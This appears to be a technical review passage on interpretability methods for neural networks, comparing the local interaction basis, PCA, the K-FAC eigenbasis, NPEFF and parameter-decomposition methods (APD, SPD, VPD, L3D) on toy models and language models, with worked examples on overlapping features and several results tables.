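LIB's advantage over PCA largely disappeared in language models. In the middle of GPT2-small, the first four LIB directions tracked position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. One marked the first token, one increased steadily along the text, and two rose and fell like waves. PCA gave very similar results.

The researchers could make little sense of most of the other directions they sampled at random. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but some weaker responses didn't fit this pattern. Another responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, which didn't explain any of its intermediate values. A description based only on the strongest responses can therefore mislead. PCA was again no better or worse.

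In both bases, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small's attention and MLP layers while raising the loss by less than 0.1, though they consider 0.1 a fairly large increase. LIB needed slightly fewer interactions in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. The remaining interactions were still too dense to interpret, and the researchers found no evidence of separate modules when they ran the grouping algorithm.

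LIB had a more consistent advantage on TinyStories-1M, a small language model, where it needed fewer interactions than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. This may be because the model is smaller, or because the Jacobians were computed from about 10 million tokens instead of 512,000. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues didn't repeat the GPT2-small test with more data, because even a similar improvement would have left too many interactions to interpret.

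"The Local Interaction Basis" suggests that LIB's basic assumption is wrong for language models. LIB can have no more features than the layer has dimensions, so if a model stores many more features in superposition, most LIB directions must mix several of them. This would explain why LIB did better on small networks with simple tasks, but the experiments don't test it directly. The Kronecker-factored eigenbasis has the same limit on the number of features.

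The researchers hoped to extend LIB to allow more features than dimensions. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) takes a step toward this by using a Jacobian to emphasize the activation directions that matter later in the network, then training a sparse autoencoder on the result. It averages the Jacobian itself, whereas LIB averages JᵀJ. If a direction raises a later activation on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the rest, the effects cancel in the average Jacobian but not in the average of JᵀJ.

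No published work seems to compare LIB directly with the K-FAC eigenbasis. The memorization paper by Merullo and colleagues, whose coauthors include Lucius Bushnaq, who led the theoretical work on LIB, compares K-FAC only with SVD and BalancedSubnet. The PCA tests are the closest substitute, because the PCA directions are the same as K-FAC's input directions except that PCA centers the activations. These tests suggest that most of those directions would be hard to interpret individually in GPT2-small, but they did not cover the output directions u_i or the ranking by curvature. A direct comparison could run the memorization edit on the same matrices in both coordinate systems, using the singular vectors of G^½ W A^½ for the interaction basis. It could then check which system preserves more arithmetic ability at the same level of recitation.

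## Whether single components are units of computation

Pruning, influence estimates and memorization edits all use many eigenbasis components at once. No published study seems to have tested whether a single component u_i v_jᵀ has one describable function. The arguments for and against this are mostly mathematical, but experiments with related methods offer some evidence.

### The case for single components

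High curvature mass usually indicates shared use, so a researcher with time to study twenty components can reasonably start with those that have the most curvature mass.

On average, the components also interfere little with one another, because the predicted increase in loss from removing several of them is the sum of the increases from removing each one. But two components can still reinforce each other on half the inputs and cancel on the other half, and a computational unit has to behave predictably on each input.

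The K-FAC eigenbasis requires no training. Merullo and colleagues note that K-FAC works on unlabeled data because it samples labels from the model itself. Two researchers with the same model and data get the same eigenvectors, apart from sign flips and ties between eigenvalues, whereas methods that learn their components have random starting points and several settings to tune.

These are good reasons to study the components, but a component could have all three advantages and still do several unrelated jobs.

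### Ties between eigenvalues

Tied eigenvalues leave the eigenvectors undetermined, so the eigenbasis can miss two equally common mechanisms. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are unavoidable in a large layer. Suppose the 4,096 eigenvalues of A span a factor of a million, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Neighboring eigenvalues then differ by 0.34%. Sampling error would tilt a typical eigenvector about 7 degrees toward its neighbors with 20 million independent samples, and neighboring eigenvectors would mix freely with 39,000. Real layers often have a few large, well-separated eigenvalues and a crowded remainder, so this objection matters least for the largest eigenvalues.

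Equal curvature masses don't make the components ambiguous if neither factor has repeated eigenvalues. For example, if G and A both have eigenvalues 2 and 1, the components u_1 v_2ᵀ and u_2 v_1ᵀ both have a curvature mass of 2. Any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector of the K-FAC matrix, but only the original two have rank one.

Extra information can break some ties within a factor. In the two-mechanism example, adding a second Kronecker product recovered the right axes. Other ties come from the network itself. If a layer copies its input and later layers use every direction equally, no choice of axes is more correct than another.

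### Features that overlap

Orthogonality is a more serious problem. Suppose a layer receives one of two features on each input, equally often. They are unit vectors d_1 and d_2, 60 degrees apart, so d_1ᵀd_2 = ½. The activation factor is

A = ½ d_1 d_1ᵀ + ½ d_2 d_2ᵀ.

Multiplying it by the sum and the difference of the features gives

A(d_1 + d_2) = 0.75 (d_1 + d_2) and A(d_1 − d_2) = 0.25 (d_1 − d_2).

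The eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the eigenvectors are v_1 = (d_1 + d_2)/√3 and v_2 = d_1 − d_2. Neither eigenvector is a feature. Both features have the same component along v_1, 0.87, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Along v_2, the first feature has a component of ½ and the second has a component of −½.

Now let the layer send the first feature to output 1 and the second to output 2, each with strength 1. If the eigenvectors of G are the two output axes, the coefficients are

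C = [[0.58, 1], [0.58, −1]].

The layer has two simple mechanisms, but it uses all four components on every input. Deleting the two components that read from v_2, the direction with less activation, makes the output (½, ½) whichever feature is present. This removes neither feature, but the output no longer shows which one is present.

The error stays large even when the two features are almost perpendicular, as features in a large network may be, because the same algebra holds at any angle. If they are 89 degrees apart and equally common, the eigenvalues are 0.509 and 0.491, and the eigenvectors are still the sum and the difference of the features, about 45 degrees from each.

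When one feature is more common than the other, the leading eigenvector lies closer to it. For example, if the features are 60 degrees apart and the first occurs on 90% of inputs, the leading eigenvector is within 3 degrees of that feature, while the other eigenvector is 33 degrees from the rarer feature. Two perpendicular axes cannot match both features, because their errors must add up to at least 30 degrees.

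### Rare mechanisms and changing data

Averaging can leave a rare feature without its own eigenvector, as well as lower its place in the ranking. Suppose ordinary inputs give A the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and one input in a thousand contains a different feature that points halfway between the two eigenvectors and has a squared length of 10. That feature adds only 0.01 to the average squared length and turns the eigenvectors by about 0.6 degrees. Neither eigenvector then lines up with the feature, even though its activations are much larger than the ordinary ones.

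A researcher could recompute A on data where the feature is common. If the feature occurs on half the inputs, the leading eigenvector comes within 1.5 degrees of the feature's direction. But collecting such data requires knowing what to look for, which removes part of the advantage of not needing labels.

The example also shows that the basis depends strongly on the data, since the leading eigenvector turned by 43 degrees without any change to the network. This makes sense for curvature, because the importance of a direction depends on the inputs, but it makes less sense for a unit of computation. A different mix of text should change how often a unit is used, but not what it does.

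Comparing the basis across several datasets would be a useful check. Components that reappear would be better candidates for units of computation, although a component might reappear only because all the datasets contain the same mixture of features.

### Bands and subspaces

A group of eigenvectors may span a meaningful space even if each eigenvector is arbitrary. This weaker claim avoids most of the objections to treating single eigenvectors as meaningful. In the 60-degree example, v_1 and v_2 span the same plane as the two features. The evidence on memorization also concerns groups of eigenvectors, since it is about wide bands of the spectrum.

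Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, uses the eigenbasis as a workspace and learns new directions inside it. The model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses by training small add-on matrices with 2.2 million weights in total. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the weight gradient for each training document.
2. Keep its amounts along the top 50 EK-FAC eigenvectors in each of 136 modules, which gives 6,800 numbers.
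3. Divide each number by the square root of its curvature, so that high-curvature directions don't dominate.
4. Learn 500 directions, called atoms, such that a few of them approximately reproduce each document's gradient.

After the division in step 3, there is much less reason to prefer one eigenvector over another. The eigenbasis defines the space and its scale, and the search for sparse combinations determines the axes.

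Some atoms corresponded to recognizable tasks, such as correcting grammar, simple arithmetic and answering yes or no. Rosser changed the model's weights along five of these atoms. Changing them along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and changing them along another reduced requests for missing information from 50% to zero. These results suggest that the subspace contains useful directions, but only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence (the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an atom's top documents) above 0.1. Rosser describes most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures.

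A subspace is also a much less specific finding than a unit. A band covering half the spectrum of a large layer contains millions of components, and its edge is somewhat arbitrary unless it falls at a gap between eigenvalues.

### The closest test of single eigenvectors

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. Their method, NPEFF, computes a Fisher matrix F(x) for each input x and approximates it as

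F(x) ≈ Σ_j b_j(x) h_j h_jᵀ, with every b_j(x) ≥ 0.

The directions h_j are the same for all inputs and don't have to be perpendicular, but the amounts b_j(x) vary by input. In the 60-degree example, applying the same factorization to each input's activation matrix would recover both features exactly, because each matrix is either d_1 d_1ᵀ or d_2 d_2ᵀ. The eigenbasis is computed after averaging these matrices over inputs, which loses this information.

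Matena and Raffel compared NPEFF with two kinds of singular vectors. The first kind came from weight gradients across the network, computed for the model's top prediction and scaled to equal length. These vectors are the eigenvectors of a matrix resembling the Fisher matrix. The second kind came from activations at the final token and forms the uncentered PCA basis, which K-FAC also uses for a layer's inputs.

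Each component was tested in two ways on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. The first test checked whether the model made the same prediction on all 16 inputs where the component was strongest. The second moved the weights along the component and used KL divergence to compare the effect on those 16 inputs with the effect on random inputs. A ratio of 1 between the two effects would mean that the component had no special connection to its top inputs.

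| Task | Same prediction: NPEFF | Same prediction: gradient vectors | Same prediction: activation vectors | KL ratio: NPEFF | KL ratio: gradient vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 classes) | 69.1% | 19.9% | 11.3% | 16.5 | 5.6 |
| Topic (10 classes) | 35.7% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 22.0 | 4.5 |
| Intent (151 classes) | 22.9% | 9.4% | 0.4% | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Trivia questions | 27.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 45.1 | 4.0 |

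The KL ratio is the better measure, since a component can be meaningful without determining the prediction. Matena and Raffel ranked the inputs for the gradient vectors in three ways and kept the best result, but these vectors still had far less selective effect than NPEFF's directions. They suggest that singular vectors capture broad patterns of variation instead of specific behaviors. Human evaluators found a common theme in 78% of NPEFF's topic components and 90% of its trivia components, compared with at most 3% of random groups of inputs.

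This is evidence against reading eigenvectors one at a time, but it doesn't test the Kronecker-factored eigenbasis, because the gradient vectors covered the whole network and didn't have to be rank-one matrices in each layer. A researcher could test that basis directly, with fairly little compute, by taking components with well-separated eigenvalues and checking whether a description of each one predicts the effect of removing it.

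### Learning components that are sparsely used

Parameter decomposition drops the requirement that components be perpendicular and instead requires that the network use few of them on any input. The original version, the attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) of Braun and colleagues, trains components to meet three conditions:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- A few of them are enough to reproduce the output on any one input.
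- Each is simple, meaning that it has low rank and spans few layers.

On each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes, keeps the few that contribute most, and trains them to match the original network's output. Each component can span the whole network, so it takes as much memory as the network. The results also depend heavily on how many components the researcher chooses to keep.

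Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, present a cheaper version, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c w_c z_cᵀ.

Here z_c is the input direction that a piece reads from and w_c is the output direction that it writes to. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A small network estimates each piece's causal importance on the current input, a number g_c from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). SPD then multiplies the piece by

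m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece stays intact, while an unimportant one can shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random changes and pushes the importance values toward zero.

Both methods passed a test that the eigenbasis would fail. The toy model of superposition is trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each column of its weight matrix stores one feature, so a good method should recover the five columns. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the learned and true columns, and the ratio of their lengths.

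| Toy model | APD: similarity | APD: length | SPD: similarity | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Suppose each of the five features is independently present on 5% of inputs, with a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A then has one eigenvector that weights all five features equally, with eigenvalue 0.0192, and four others with tied eigenvalues of 0.0160. No eigenvector of A lines up with a single feature. On the output side, G has only two eigenvectors, so they can't match the five columns, which point in different directions.

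In another toy model, a layer of 50 neurons approximates 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input feature. SPD split the layer's input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. APD divided the output matrix into about 100 components, but SPD found 50 pieces that the network always uses together, which amount to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because of a poorly chosen setting. The disagreement shows that learned components can also depend on the researcher's choices.

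SPD doesn't remove ties between equally good decompositions either. In a toy model of superposition with a two-by-two identity matrix inserted, SPD found two pieces that add up to that matrix. The network needs both pieces on nearly every input, so many other pairs would have done equally well.

VPD, the version for language models, adds a search for the most damaging removals. When Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) increased the number of available pieces eightfold on the 67-million-parameter model, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is a good sign, because sparse methods often split one feature into narrower ones when more pieces are available.

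The sparse description loses some accuracy. When the model ran only on the pieces with an importance above zero, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The eigenbasis doesn't lose accuracy in this way, but it doesn't identify which parts of the model are needed for each input.

Some VPD pieces also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on the sign of the activation along z_c. The eigenvector v_2 in the 60-degree example has the same problem. VPD discourages this with an extra penalty on frequently used pieces. But sparsity can't separate mechanisms that are always active together, a limit raised in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues. The eigenbasis doesn't rely on sparsity, so it could still separate such mechanisms if they used perpendicular directions with different curvatures.

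Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) starts from gradients, as K-FAC does. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) measure the difference between the model's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input, then compute the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. They learn a set of low-rank directions such that each gradient can be approximately reconstructed from a few of them. The directions can overlap and can span several layers.

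| Method | Starting point | Components can overlap | Components add up to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenbasis | Averages of activations and gradients | No | Yes, with coefficients C_ij |
| APD, SPD and VPD | The weights | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| L3D | Gradients for pairs of inputs | Yes | No |

L3D recovered the five features in the toy model of superposition, though its error in reconstructing the gradients was 19%. In a harder model with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs, different mechanisms shared the same weights. L3D found one direction per input with an error of 6.4%, and the connection strengths calculated from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). In a deeper network that squares five numbers, it found one direction per number but had an error of 32%. Moving the weights along one of these directions mainly changed the output for that direction's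 number.

Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to an attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. Many of the 100 directions had a recognizable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank", but the error was 40%. Like curvature, L3D can't measure how much the current weights use a direction, because it relies only on gradients.

### Grouping learned components by curvature

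K-FAC might still help to group components that another method has found. A mechanism can consist of several rank-one pieces, so parameter decomposition needs a way to group them. In the 2026 Goodfire research note *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, William Mayner tested ten similarity measures for this purpose, including K-FAC and joint activity, which treats two pieces as similar if they tend to be important on the same inputs.

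A natural K-FAC similarity between the pieces w_1 z_1ᵀ and w_2 z_2ᵀ is

(w_1ᵀ G w_2)(z_1ᵀ A z_2),

scaled so that each piece has a similarity of 1 with itself. It is high if the two pieces read similar activations and write to outputs that affect the loss in similar ways.

Mayner used 20 small networks with known mechanisms and scored each measure in two ways. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is based on how often a grouping and the true one agree on whether a pair of pieces belongs together, corrected for chance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. The area under the curve (AUC) does not require a grouping. It is the probability that a random pair from the same mechanism has a higher similarity than a random pair from different mechanisms, so an uninformative measure scores 0.5.

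| Similarity measure | ARI | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Output gradients only | −0.01 | 0.42 |

K-FAC can have a high AUC and still group pieces poorly because wrong pairs greatly outnumber right ones. Suppose a network has 100 mechanisms with two pieces each, so that every piece has one correct partner and 198 incorrect ones. With an AUC of 0.94, about 12 of the incorrect partners would typically look more similar to the piece than the correct one does, which is enough to ruin the grouping.

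K-FAC's ARI also depended on how the pieces had been learned. It was 0.80 on the five networks decomposed with VPD but averaged about 0.06 on the 15 decomposed with SPD. Joint activity scored at least 0.97 in every family of networks.

These networks suit joint activity especially well because each mechanism handles one input feature and all its pieces are needed when that feature appears. Mayner also built 27 artificial decompositions in which joint activity carried no useful information. On these, K-FAC had an ARI of 0.31, while joint activity scored about zero. K-FAC can therefore find some structure that joint activity misses, though Mayner treats this result as a diagnostic of one artificial setup.

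Mayner divided the VPD pieces of the 67-million-parameter language model, whose true mechanisms are unknown, into 1,024 groups and measured how much the model's predictions changed when it ran on only some of the groups. The predictions changed more with the K-FAC groups than with the joint-activity groups, with an average KL divergence about 0.011 higher. Even a control that ignored the direction of the gradients changed the predictions less than K-FAC did.

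K-FAC groups were also worse at isolating particular behaviors. For example, the model should continue the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Running the model on only the selected joint-activity groups restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", compared with 0.1% for the K-FAC groups. Removing the K-FAC groups disrupted unrelated text less, but this may be partly because they contributed less to the model's behavior.

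The study is a research note on small models. It tests K-FAC as a measure of similarity between pieces produced by SPD or VPD, not K-FAC eigenvectors as components. Any two different eigenbasis components have a K-FAC similarity of exactly zero, so the measure cannot group them. Finding out which ones work together would require other evidence, such as whether they are needed on the same inputs.
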